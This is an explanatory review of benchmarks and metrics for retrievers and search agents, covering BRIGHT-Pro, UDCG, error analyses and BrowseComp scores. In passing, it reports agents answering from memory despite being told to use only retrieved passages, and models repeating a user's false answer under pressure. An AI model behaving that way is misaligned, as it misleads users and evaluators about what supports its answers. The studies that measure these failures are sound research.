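Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, built BRIGHT-Pro, a benchmark for comparing how retrievers score alone with how much they help an agent. It extends BRIGHT, a benchmark by Hongjin Su and colleagues in which finding the relevant passages takes some reasoning, not just matching the query's words or topic. BRIGHT-Pro uses the queries BRIGHT took from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. BRIGHT's annotators had followed links in good answers and labelled passages from the linked pages as relevant. Those passages usually came from only one or two pages per query, so a retriever could score well by finding several that made the same point.

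BRIGHT-Pro has 739 queries in seven fields, including biology, economics and robotics, and a corpus of 526,319 passages. Expert annotators split each question into the separate points that a good answer needs, an average of 3.7 per question, which Zhao and colleagues call aspects. The annotators rated the importance of each aspect from 1 to 5, and these ratings became weights that add up to 1. They then looked for passages with explicit evidence for each aspect and rechecked the passages that BRIGHT had labeled as relevant, some of which were only weakly related to the question.

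One question is whether Neanderthals needed vitamin C in their diet. It has four aspects: making vitamin C requires a particular enzyme, the gene for that enzyme is broken in humans and related primates, the gene broke about 61 to 63 million years ago, and Neanderthals belong to the same lineage. The first three aspects have a weight of 0.27 each, and the last has a weight of 0.18. An agent that received five good passages about the enzyme would still lack evidence about Neanderthals.

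### How alpha-nDCG works

The main ranking score in BRIGHT-Pro is alpha-nDCG, which gives less credit to a passage if earlier passages have already covered its aspect. The credit for the passage at position $r$ is

$$G(r)=\sum_{j} w_j\,rel_{rj}\,(1-\alpha)^{C_j(r-1)}$$

$w_j$ is the weight of aspect $j$, $rel_{rj}$ is 1 if the passage at rank $r$ supports that aspect and 0 otherwise, and $C_j(r-1)$ is the number of higher-ranked passages that support it. Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so a second passage on the same aspect gets half the credit and a third gets a quarter. The discount for position and the comparison with an ideal list are the same as in ordinary nDCG.

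Suppose a question has three aspects, each with a weight of 1 for simplicity. One retriever returns three passages on the same aspect, and another returns one passage on each:

$$1+\frac{0.5}{1.585}+\frac{0.25}{2}=1.44 \qquad\qquad 1+\frac{1}{1.585}+\frac{1}{2}=2.13$$

The second list is ideal, so its alpha-nDCG is 1, and the first list scores 0.68. Ordinary nDCG gives both lists the same score because all six passages are relevant.

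Although the two formulas can differ this much on a single list, they ranked the 13 retrievers in BRIGHT-Pro in the same order, with similar gaps between them. Zhao and colleagues also computed weighted aspect recall, which ignores order and adds up the weights of all aspects covered at least once in the top 25. Ranking by this metric swapped only two retrievers, which had nearly equal scores. The new labels seem to have affected the ranking more than the new formula did. For example, ReasonIR-8B was sixth of the 13 on the original BRIGHT labels and eleventh on BRIGHT-Pro under either nDCG formula. Part of that drop could come from scoring the top 25 results instead of the top 10.

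### The same retrievers inside an agent

The 13 retrievers scored from 39.4 to 68.0 out of 100 on alpha-nDCG when given the full question as a single query. Zhao and colleagues then gave ten of them, one at a time, to the same agent. The agent made exactly three searches per question, each returning five passages, and after each search it wrote an answer using all the passages it had found so far. GPT-5 graded each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. A 5 means the answer matches or exceeds the reference, and a 4 means it is slightly worse but still correct.

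| Retriever | Alone (alpha-nDCG@25) | Quality after 1 search, GPT-5-mini | Quality after 3 searches, GPT-5-mini | Quality after 3 searches, Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 68.0 | 3.95 | 4.31 | 3.89 |
| DIVER-4B-1020 | 63.7 | 3.77 | 4.16 | 3.66 |
| DIVER-4B | 59.9 | 3.78 | 4.29 | 3.73 |
| RTriever-4B | 55.3 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 3.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.5 | 3.74 | 4.10 | 3.64 |
| INSTRUCTOR-XL | 46.3 | 3.50 | 4.14 | 3.52 |
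| GTE-7B | 45.5 | 3.84 | 4.23 | 3.72 |
| GritLM | 44.1 | 3.74 | 4.07 | 3.58 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 41.0 | 3.65 | 4.11 | 3.43 |
| BM25 | 40.3 | 3.67 | 4.12 | 3.66 |

With GPT-5-mini as the agent, answer quality after three searches ranged only from 4.07 to 4.31 across retrievers. That gap of 0.24 equals one extra grade on 42 of the 175 test questions. The gap was 0.45 after a single search, so searching again roughly halved it. Qwen3.5 depended more on its retriever, with a gap of 0.46 after three searches, and its answers got lower grades throughout.

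A retriever's ranking score without an agent still predicted fairly well how it would rank on final answer quality, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for GPT-5-mini and 0.61 for Qwen3.5. The retriever that scored best without an agent was also the best with both agents. But even a large difference in ranking score didn't always predict which retriever would lead to better answers. DIVER-4B-1020 scored 18 points higher than GTE-7B without an agent, yet both agents wrote slightly better answers with GTE-7B.

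In a second test, the agent decided for itself when to stop. GPT-5-mini's answers then averaged between 4.35 and 4.51, depending on the retriever. BGE-Reasoner-8B no longer led, with an average of 4.43, compared with 4.42 for BM25 and 4.51 for GTE-7B. But the better retriever did reduce the number of searches. The agent made 5.1 per question with BGE-Reasoner-8B, 5.7 with BM25, 6.7 with GTE-7B and 7.2 with ReasonIR-8B. Someone who pays for each search might reasonably choose a retriever by its ranking score even if the answers are equally good.

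### Why BM25 rose

BM25 ranked last of these ten retrievers when scored alone, at 40.3. After three searches by GPT-5-mini, its alpha-nDCG was 51.5, the sixth highest. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to follow-up queries with concrete keywords, which suit BM25 because it matches words.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers the top 25 results for all 739 queries and the second covers 15 results from three searches on 175 queries. The scores after each search also suggest a slightly different explanation, that the agent's first rewriting of the question probably helped BM25 more than the later searches did. BM25 already scored 44.5 after the first search, about level with Qwen3-8B and DIVER-4B-1020, and its gain over the next two searches was close to the average for the ten retrievers. The original questions average 131 words, many of them irrelevant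 to the search, and a language model can reduce them to a few useful keywords.

BM25 therefore depends on how well the agent writes queries. With Qwen3.5, it scored only 41.3 after three searches and ranked eighth of the ten. Hsu and colleagues likewise found on BrowseComp-Plus that well-configured BM25 can be enough when the agent is capable.

### The sample and the judge

The agent tests used 175 questions, 25 from each field. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is plausible on a five-point scale, each average has a margin of error of about ±0.12. The gap between the top and bottom of the table would then probably be real, but most of the order in between could be due to chance.

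GPT-5 was the only judge and also wrote the reference answers, using the labelled passages. To check the reference answers, Zhao and colleagues had annotators write their own answers to 40 questions. The two sets scored almost the same in a blind rating, with 4.85 for GPT-5 and 4.90 for the annotators. This supports the quality of the references but doesn't show that GPT-5's grades match those of people. GPT-5 may also favour answers from GPT-5-mini, a related model. That would raise every retriever's scores and could hide differences between retrievers by pushing all the answers towards the top of the scale.

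GPT-5's grades can be generous. One user asked what a value in a climate dataset meant and how to get the data in bulk. All seven of the agent's searches were about the first question, and it found no labelled passage for the second, but GPT-5 still gave the answer 3 out of 5.

A more serious problem is that the agents may have answered some questions from memory. The prompt told the agent to use only the retrieved passages, but the judge didn't see those passages, so it couldn't check whether the agent had complied. StackExchange discussions are public, so the models have probably read many of them in training. Zhao and colleagues don't report the agents' scores without search, which would show how much the retriever could have contributed.

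### Where the retriever matters more

On BrowseComp-Plus, changing the retriever can greatly change an agent's accuracy. *AgentIR* (2026) introduced a retriever trained on search agents' runs and tested it with Tongyi-DeepResearch. The agent's accuracy was about 34% with BM25, 49% with a general-purpose dense retriever and 66% with the new retriever. The agent also needed fewer searches per question with the new retriever (25.9) than with BM25 (32.9).

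The type of question probably explains much of the contrast with BRIGHT-Pro. A BrowseComp-Plus question has one obscure answer, and an agent that misses the page containing it can rarely work it out. Liu and Zhu looked at 366 questions for which some of their agents had retrieved a gold document and others hadn't. Agents that had retrieved a gold document answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. One BRIGHT-Pro question is whether buying a Christmas tree is sustainable, which an agent can answer well from many different passages or from general knowledge.

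More searching doesn't always make up for a weak retriever. In *ScholarCatalyst*, 30% of the correct papers were missing from the retriever's top 100, and the agents found almost none of them.

How much a better ranking improves answers also depends on how much of the search the harness assigns to the retriever. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), the agent first writes a Boolean query, which uses operators such as AND and OR to decide which pages are eligible, and a dense retriever only puts those pages in order. Accuracy ranged from 34.6% to 38.0% across six dense retrievers. Predicting the improvement from a ranking score also requires information about the questions and the harness.

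### Distracting passages and UDCG

nDCG also treats all irrelevant passages alike. A person can skip a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't contain the answer, whereas a language model may take an answer from it. Trappolini and colleagues gave six models one relevant passage together with four irrelevant ones. When the irrelevant passages were strongly distracting instead of weakly distracting, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points. For Llama 70B, the largest model in the test, it fell from 90.3% to 83.5%.

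Their alternative to nDCG is UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain). The first step is to give a model the question and each passage separately, with instructions to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The passage's utility $u$ is the probability that the model answers, made negative if the passage is irrelevant. For example, an irrelevant passage has a utility of −0.9 if the model answers 90% of the time.

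For a list of $k$ passages, UDCG combines two totals, the sum $P$ of the positive utilities and the sum $N$ of the negative ones:

$$\mathrm{UDCG}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{P+\gamma N}{k}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how much distraction counts. Trappolini and colleagues use 1/3, so three fully distracting passages cancel out one fully useful passage. The function $\sigma$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. A passage's position in the list does not affect the score.

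A list with one useful passage (utility 0.9) and four weak distractors (−0.1 each) has a value inside the brackets of $(0.9-0.4/3)/5=0.153$ and a UDCG of about 0.54. If the distractors have utilities of −0.9 instead, the value is $(0.9-3.6/3)/5=-0.06$ and UDCG drops to about 0.49. nDCG is the same for both lists if the useful passage is in the same position. The UDCG scores are close because, with $\gamma$ at 1/3, the formula only produces scores from 0.42 for the worst possible list to 0.73 for a list of perfect passages. UDCG is therefore suitable for comparing lists, but its scores mean little as percentages.

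Choosing passages by utility mainly prevents wrong answers. In another test, Trappolini and colleagues selected the best five of 25 passages for each question, once by relevance labels and once by utility. With Llama 70B, selecting by utility raised correct answers only from 78.4% to 80.2%, but it cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0% and raised refusals from 12.1% to 16.7%. The other five models showed the same pattern. Distracting passages thus affect whether a model declines to answer when it hasn't found one, and a relevance score doesn't measure this effect.

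### How well UDCG predicts accuracy

To compare the metrics, Trappolini and colleagues made ten random sets of five passages for each question and had a model answer from each set. They ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers, and computed the rank correlation between this order and the one each metric gave. These are the averages over five question sets:

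| Model | nDCG | Precision | UDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Llama 8B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Llama 70B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

UDCG did better than nDCG with every model and on every question set. The average gain was 0.10 on a base of 0.54, which is about 18%, not the 36% the paper reports.

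More than a third of this improvement comes from ignoring order, since plain precision already does better than nDCG. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the average correlation is 0.52 for nDCG and 0.55 for precision. It rises to 0.58 when the metric accounts for how useful each relevant passage is to the model, and to 0.61 when it also subtracts for distractors. Subtracting for distractors, the most novel part of UDCG, therefore adds about 0.03.

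Trappolini and colleagues also trained a version with a separate weight for each position. Its average correlation was the same to two decimal places, so the dip in the middle seems to matter little in a list of only five passages. It could matter more for an agent that has collected dozens of result lists in one long context.

Half of the passage sets in the test contained no relevant passage, and the scoring rules never counted an answer from such a set as correct. This helps all the metrics, because any metric that distinguishes sets with a relevant passage from sets without one will correlate with the outcome.

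UDCG also counts a passage as equally harmful whatever else is on the list. In *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the harm depended on the other passages. The paper tested six open models on multiple-choice questions that each model could already answer without help. A true passage about the wrong year, place or person led the models to a wrong answer in 29.3% of cases when given alone, but in 0.9% when they also had the right passage. Passages with a false claim about the right subject still misled them in 21.0% of cases when they also had the right passage. That rate was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when it came second. UDCG would miss both the effect of adding the right passage and the effect of order. These effects may be smaller or larger for questions that a model can't answer from memory, which are the ones people need search for.

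### Are newer models less distracted?

Trappolini and colleagues tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best agents of late 2026. Each model answered from one set of passages and could not search again or open a page. The questions had short, checkable answers, so the results may not apply to long reports. UDCG also needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

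Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, argues against building a penalty for distraction into a metric, because recent models seem to cope with distractors better. His alternative, RA-nWG, asks how close the retrieved set comes to the best set of the same size. Passages have grades from 1 to 5, and the metric adds up their weights without regard to order:

$$\mathrm{RA\text{-}nWG@}K=\frac{\text{total weight of the }K\text{ retrieved passages}}{\text{total weight of the best }K\text{ passages available}}$$

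A grade of 5 always has a weight of 1, and lower grades count for less when many passages have them. If two passages with grade 5 and ten with grade 4 are available, each grade 4 has a weight of 0.1, so the best five passages have a total weight of 2.3. Five passages with grade 4 score 0.5/2.3, or 0.22, while both passages with grade 5 and three useless ones score 2/2.3, or 0.87. This suits an agent that needs one decisive document, but the score would be the same if the three useless passages were highly misleading. For easily distracted models, Dallaire recommends separately reporting the share of low-graded passages. Dallaire also calls the claim about newer models a hypothesis that still needs testing.

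The available evidence doesn't support well the idea that stronger models are harder to distract. Within the Llama family, UDCG's advantage over nDCG is about 0.09 at all three sizes, and strong distractors hurt the 70-billion-parameter model slightly more than the smallest one. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added misleading passages, written by a language model, to 11 existing benchmarks. On one set of questions that require several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in 2025, dropped from 84% to 33%. gpt-oss-120B, which had scored lower without distractors, dropped only from 77% to 72%. Giving the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator improved their results on clean inputs but worsened them when there were distractors. Passages written to mislead are probably harder than most of what a search engine returns, so the size of these drops is a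 poor guide to ordinary searches.

More recent models have the problem too. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash the right evidence mixed with outdated, irrelevant and fabricated documents. Reordering the documents, filtering them and organising the evidence each left accuracy below what the models reached with the right evidence alone. All three models are small or mid-sized, and none could search again to check a suspicious document.

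## Experiments that separate failing to find a source from failing to use it

When a search agent gives a wrong answer, it may have failed to find a useful page, seen one in a result list but not opened it, or read one and still answered incorrectly.

A right answer is ambiguous too, because the agent may have guessed it. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a test of two language models with tools, 21 final answers had no support in anything the model had seen. Of these, 11 were correct and would have counted as successes in an accuracy score. The split was nearly even because each prompt had two versions that the model couldn't tell apart, and a guess that was right in one was wrong in the other. When a control program then fetched the missing evidence, the models corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones.

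### Sorting errors by what the searches returned

Liu, Zhu and colleagues split the errors of six agents on BrowseComp-Plus into retrieval gaps, where the agent failed to find a gold document, and utilization gaps, where it failed to use one. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of errors for five of the agents. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, utilization gaps made up 52.0%.

These figures include runs that ended without an answer. Tongyi-DeepResearch gave no answer in 38.0% of its runs, mostly because the text it had collected exceeded the model's context window. Among completed runs, failures to find make up 39.0% of Tongyi's errors, down from 56.9%, and 24.4% of Kimi's, down from 48.0%. So when Kimi gave a wrong answer, it had usually retrieved a gold document.

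In 55% to 67% of the failures to find, the agent retrieved no document supporting any clue. Misreading one clue can make an agent search for the wrong thing entirely. One question described a US state that borders a region of a neighbouring country and asked for the state's bird. GLM 5.1, the most accurate of the six agents, took the border clue to mean that the place could be abroad, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and answered "Himalayan monal". The correct answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho.

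All six agents used the same retriever, but their average recall of gold documents ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, so the difference must come from their queries. Between 77% and 94% of searches added no new evidence, and runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as correct ones. The extra length is probably more a result of failure than a cause of it, since an agent that hasn't found the answer has a reason to keep searching.

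Liu and colleagues also ran four of the agents on 200 questions over the live web, where failures to find a source made up 68% to 88% of errors. This result is less certain because the live web has no relevance labels, so a judge model had to decide whether each agent had found enough.

Failures to use a source have different causes. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 19.9% of an agent's answers marked wrong were essentially correct but lost credit for formatting. They identify these answers by how closely their spelling matches the correct answer. By that measure, "7 March 1995" is 92% similar to "7 March 1994", so the estimate probably includes real errors. They also gave GPT-4o all the evidence for each question, and it answered 87.5% correctly. They treat this as a ceiling, but GPT-4.1 reached 93.5% in a similar test, so the limit depends on the model reading the evidence.

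Liu and colleagues also count a document as found when the agent saw only an extract from it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* adds a category called selection failure, in which a gold page appeared in the results but the agent never opened it. On a version of BrowseComp-Plus, the main problem was that agents retrieved no gold page and answered wrongly, which happened on 42.7% to 46.5% of questions. On two Wikipedia-based question sets, the main problem was that agents opened a gold page and still answered wrongly, which happened on 48.2% to 60.1% of questions. The second range is probably too high, because the paper scored answers by exact match.

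### Replaying a model's own mistakes

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, controlled what evidence reached the model to test whether it would answer correctly if it read the right page, which sorting errors after a run doesn't show. They asked four open models the BrowseComp-Plus questions without search and kept the wrong answers. They then put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation, supplied passages, and asked for an answer again. The models had no search tool in this part of the study, which covered 709 questions and 26,665 test conditions.

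The passages were of three kinds, and a fourth condition supplied none:

- **Neutral:** text on the topic that doesn't contain the answer.
- **Partial:** text from evidence documents that don't contain the answer.
- **Complete:** text from all the evidence documents, including a passage with the answer.

The wrong answer appeared as the model's hedged guess, as the model's confident statement, or as a claim by a user who was "certain" and asked the model to confirm it. In another condition, it didn't appear. Each model received the same passages in the same order regardless of the wording. The accuracy figures below are for complete evidence.

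| Model | No earlier answer | Confident earlier answer | User insists | Repeats the wrong answer when the user insists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% | 4.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% | 49.1% |

Nemotron lost 16.1 points after a confident earlier answer, although the correct answer was in the passages it had just received. The other three models' scores barely changed. When the user was insistent, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6. Nemotron mostly repeated the user's answer, whereas gpt-oss more often declined to answer, with refusals rising from 0.4% to 8.3%. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since a model that says it can't confirm a false claim hasn't made an error.

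Earlier answers had a wider effect when the passages were neutral. Gemma often declined to answer then, which is correct when the evidence is missing, but its refusal rate dropped by 31.9 points after a confident earlier answer. Of the 383 questions it declined without an earlier answer, it repeated the wrong answer on 160 when there was one. An agent that has committed to an answer may therefore be less likely to say that it found nothing.

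The complete passages contain the answer, but Pagadala and colleagues did not check that the passages prove every step leading to it, so gaps in the passages may have caused some of the errors. This doesn't affect the comparison between wordings, because the passages were the same for each wording.

### Placing the page and supplying the passage

In the second part of the study, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron used a search tool that returned five results per query, each with a 500-character preview. The agents could open pages and had up to 20 rounds of tool use. On 100 questions where the conversation already contained a wrong answer, returning 20 results instead of five raised recall of gold documents by 8.6 points. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0), so a modest benefit remains possible.

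Pagadala and colleagues then intervened in the search, on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In some runs they placed the gold page at the top of the first result list. In others they put a decisive or neutral passage directly into the model's context at the start. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for runs without a wrong earlier answer and the second for runs with one.

| Measure | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
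|---|---|---|
| Opened a decisive source, unaided search | 24%, 32% | 19%, 8% |
| Opened a decisive source, gold page placed first | 40%, 36% | 38%, 46% |
| Accuracy gain from placing the gold page first | 22.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Accuracy gain from supplying the decisive passage | 57.1 points | 26.0 points |
| Accuracy gain of the decisive passage over a neutral one | 51.0 points | 22.4 points |

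Even when the right page was at the top of the list, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of their runs, so a better retriever alone would have left many of these errors uncorrected. The gains are imprecise because there were so few questions. Qwen3.5's gain of 51.0 points could be anywhere from 35 to 66, and Nemotron's gain from placing the page first could be due to chance.

Nemotron gained less from the decisive passage mainly because it often failed to answer. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the passage from the start but searched until it ran out of rounds, then returned nothing when asked for a final answer. It was right 21 of the 26 times it gave an answer that the scoring program could read. With the same passages and no search tool, it had answered correctly 89% of the time. Pagadala and colleagues had switched off both models' reasoning mode for the runs with interventions,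 so Nemotron might be better at judging when to stop searching in normal use.

Other agents also have trouble stopping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents correctly judged a source's results useless but kept querying it. When the agents knew their action limit, it seems to have determined when they stopped. Doubling it from eight actions to sixteen moved their typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth and didn't improve their success.

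### Types of search error

Yu and colleagues sort errors into five types by what the agent did during the search. An agent ignores evidence if its results contain a useful fact that it doesn't use. It skims if it relies on the short extracts in result lists when the answer is only on the full page. It stops early if it answers before gathering everything the question needs. The other two types are following an irrelevant trail for several steps and writing vague or repetitive queries.

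GPT-5 labelled runs by MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini on four benchmarks. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, GAIA tests multi-step questions for general assistants, and XBench-DS contains Chinese search questions. Each row covers 100 runs, except GAIA, which has 103.

| Benchmark and model | Ignored evidence | Skimmed | Stopped early | Irrelevant trail | Poor queries | No error | Accuracy |
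|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, MiroThinker | 12 | 17 | 4 | 9 | 47 | 17 | 17% |
| BrowseComp, GPT-5-mini | 2 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 41 | 14 | 15% |
| BrowseComp-zh, MiroThinker | 8 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 25 | 45 | 42% |
| BrowseComp-zh, GPT-5-mini | 1 | 14 | 38 | 0 | 20 | 27 | 29% |
| GAIA, MiroThinker | 12 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 64 | 63% |
| GAIA, GPT-5-mini | 1 | 4 | 41 | 1 | 3 | 53 | 56% |
| XBench-DS, MiroThinker | 18 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 72 | 73% |
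| XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 75 | 1 | 3 | 19 | 41% |

Poor queries were the most common error on BrowseComp for both MiroThinker and GPT-5-mini, which fits Liu and colleagues' result that most agents fail mainly at finding evidence. On the easier benchmarks, MiroThinker more often overlooked what it had retrieved, while GPT-5-mini mostly stopped too soon.

On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini answered 41 questions correctly, but only 19 of its runs had no errors. At least 22 of its correct answers therefore came from runs that the judge marked as flawed, most of them probably because the search ended early. Stopping early isn't always a mistake if the model can already answer without searching, but a reader would have no retrieved evidence to check.

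The judge saw the correct answer along with the log. In the other seven rows, the share of runs without an error differs from accuracy by at most five points, so the labels may partly reflect whether the answer was right. The task-level prompt printed in the paper doesn't list ignoring evidence or skimming as categories, so it's unclear how the judge assigned them. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) labels errors more finely. It marks the parts of 2,790 runs where something went wrong, and experts verified the annotation.

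### SearchAtlas: predicting correctness from the structure of a search

Sang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAtlas*, tested whether the way an agent assembles its evidence predicts a correct answer. They turned each run log into a graph in which every query is a point. A query is linked to a later query, or to the answer, if the later text uses something the earlier query retrieved. Links from a separate point mark facts the model seems to have supplied from memory. A language model added most of the links, and its graphs matched 100 human-made graphs with an average F1 of 0.86.

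The graph gives three measures:

- **Shape of the support.** If each clue depends on the answer to the previous one, the evidence should form a chain, and the measure is the share of relevant links on the longest path to the answer. If eight of ten links are on that path, the score is 0.8. If the clues can be checked separately, the measure is instead the share of links that go straight to the answer.
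- **Use of the clues.** This is the share of the question's requirements that appear in the queries supporting the answer.
- **Reliance on memory.** This measures how much unsupported information enters those queries or the answer itself.

Sang and colleagues put the three measures on a common scale and added them up, with reliance on memory counting against the run. They tested the total on 1,350 runs by five agents. Averaged over agents, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.840 to 0.856, depending on the question set. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5.

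The score classified 77.6% of runs correctly, using a cut-off chosen on other questions. A judge model that read the full log was right on 73.8% of runs, and one that saw only the queries was right on 67.7%. Labelling every run as wrong would have given an accuracy of about 58%. The full-log judge was too strict and recognised fewer than half of the correct runs, so tuning its cut-off might have narrowed the gap.

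An agent can search for every clue in a question and still base its answer on an unrelated line of searches, so where a clue appears in the search matters. On BrowseComp, counting clues used anywhere in the run gave an AUC of 0.459, no better than chance, while counting only those on the main path to the answer raised it to 0.764.

A well-organised search can still lead to a wrong answer. Sang and colleagues examined 100 runs in which the score and the outcome disagreed, and 68 of these had high scores but wrong answers. In one of the 68, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to the musician Bruno Mars, then gathered more material about him while ignoring facts that contradicted the question. The graph of its searches still scored well because the searches built on one another. Among the correct runs with low scores, some agents repeated nearly identical queries and a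 few relied on memory.

### What run logs add to recall and accuracy

Recall and accuracy don't measure what an agent does between receiving search results and answering. In the 100-question test by Pagadala and colleagues, a wrong earlier answer reappeared as the final answer in 10 runs by Qwen3.5 and 21 by Nemotron. According to the logs, Qwen3.5 had retrieved the gold page in eight of its ten runs but opened it in only three, while Nemotron had retrieved it in none of its runs. So Qwen3.5 needed to open more of the pages it found, while Nemotron needed better searches. Accuracy also gives the same score to a wrong answer and to a run that hit its limit and returned nothing, but the two can be told apart in the logs.

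Reading the responses can also expose mistakes in the scoring. In a synthetic test, a small model gave 800 correct answers, 400 without a wrong earlier answer and 400 with one. Pagadala and colleagues' program marked 154 of the first group correct and none of the second, which made the wrong earlier answer appear to have a very large effect. Many of the answers ended with a source marker that the prompt had requested, and the program treated it as part of the answer.

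Pagadala and colleagues recommend recording the queries, the ranked results, the version of each page opened, the exact passages that entered the model's context, the reason the run ended, and the final answer. Even with all of this, an evaluator can't tell whether the model based its answer on a page it opened. To test that, the evaluator has to change the evidence and run the question again.

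## BrowseComp: short answers from the live web

BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from BrowseComp. In BrowseComp, agents search the live web, where nobody has labelled the relevant pages, so each run is scored only on whether the final answer is correct. This makes the benchmark easy to run on any agent, and OpenAI and Anthropic both report the score for new models.

### Writing a question backwards

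For *BrowseComp*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had people write the 1,266 questions. Each writer started with an answer, such as a person, event or object, and looked up several facts about it. The writer then chose facts that each fit many candidates and combined them into a question that should have only one answer.

One BrowseComp question asks for the title of a paper presented at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, between 2018 and 2023. The clues are that the first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and the fourth was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. The question writer only had to open one paper and look up two of its authors. A direct search for the answer would mean checking author biographies for thousands of papers, because the papers rarely mention where anyone studied. But a few searches are enough to confirm or reject a candidate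 title.

Question writers had to check that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent all failed the question, and that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five simple Google searches. They also aimed for questions that another person couldn't solve in ten minutes. A second person tried some of the questions, and writers whose questions were solved more than 40% of the time had to revise them. Because the model check removed questions that OpenAI's own models could answer, those models' low scores at launch are partly a result of how the benchmark was built.

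A writer who works backwards from a chosen answer knows that it fits every clue but can't check every other possible answer. Wei and colleagues told writers to add clues if they were unsure that the answer was unique, but a second valid answer could still exist, and the judge model would mark it wrong.

### The human baseline and the first scores

Other members of the writing team attempted 1,255 of the questions without AI tools, and could give up after two hours. They gave up on 888 and answered 367. Their answers matched the reference on 317 questions, or 25% of those attempted. Human error probably explains most of the 50 mismatches, but some may have been due to valid alternative answers or mistakes in the reference.

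These were the scores at launch in April 2025:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| o1 | 9.9% | 65% |
| Deep research | 51.5% | 91% |

Giving GPT-4o a browser barely improved its score. o1, which reasoned at length before answering, scored higher without a browser than GPT-4o did with one. OpenAI had trained the deep research agent on data meant to teach it this kind of task, so its 51.5% score is weaker evidence of how well it would handle other kinds of search.

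Wei and colleagues also ran deep research 64 times on each question. It got 16% right every time and 14% wrong every time. When they gave it the correct answers to the questions it had always missed, it could usually find supporting pages, so most of these questions were solvable.

### Scores in 2026

A third-party leaderboard, Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, listed ChatGPT Agent first in November 2025 with 68.9%. GPT-5 scored 54.9%, and several open models scored between 40% and 47%. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 84%.

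The newest comparison from a laboratory is on OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Each figure is the model's highest score at any effort setting, and the page gives no token budget for BrowseComp. With 1,266 questions, a score near 91% has a margin of error of about ±1.5 points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

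Even the same model can have different scores in different sources. R&D World (2026), which compiled figures from the laboratories' documents in June, lists 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and treats Fable 5 as effectively equal because both use the same weights. OpenAI's figure for Fable 5 is 0.6 points lower, or about eight questions. The gap may exist because an older model takes over when a safety filter stops Fable 5, or it may be ordinary variation between runs.

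### Token budgets and teams of agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the harness behind the model's BrowseComp score. The agent could search, fetch pages and write code that called these tools. Whenever its context reached 50,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier material with a summary, and the agent could continue until it had used 10 million tokens in total. Anthropic turned off the model's thinking mode because the model scored better on BrowseComp without it.

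Most questions didn't need the full token limit, but it made a substantial difference on very hard ones, and accuracy rose as Anthropic increased it from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could use the extra tokens to improve their accuracy, but Sonnet 4.5 could not. At the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 was 20 points more accurate than Opus 4.5, so the newer model also searched better.

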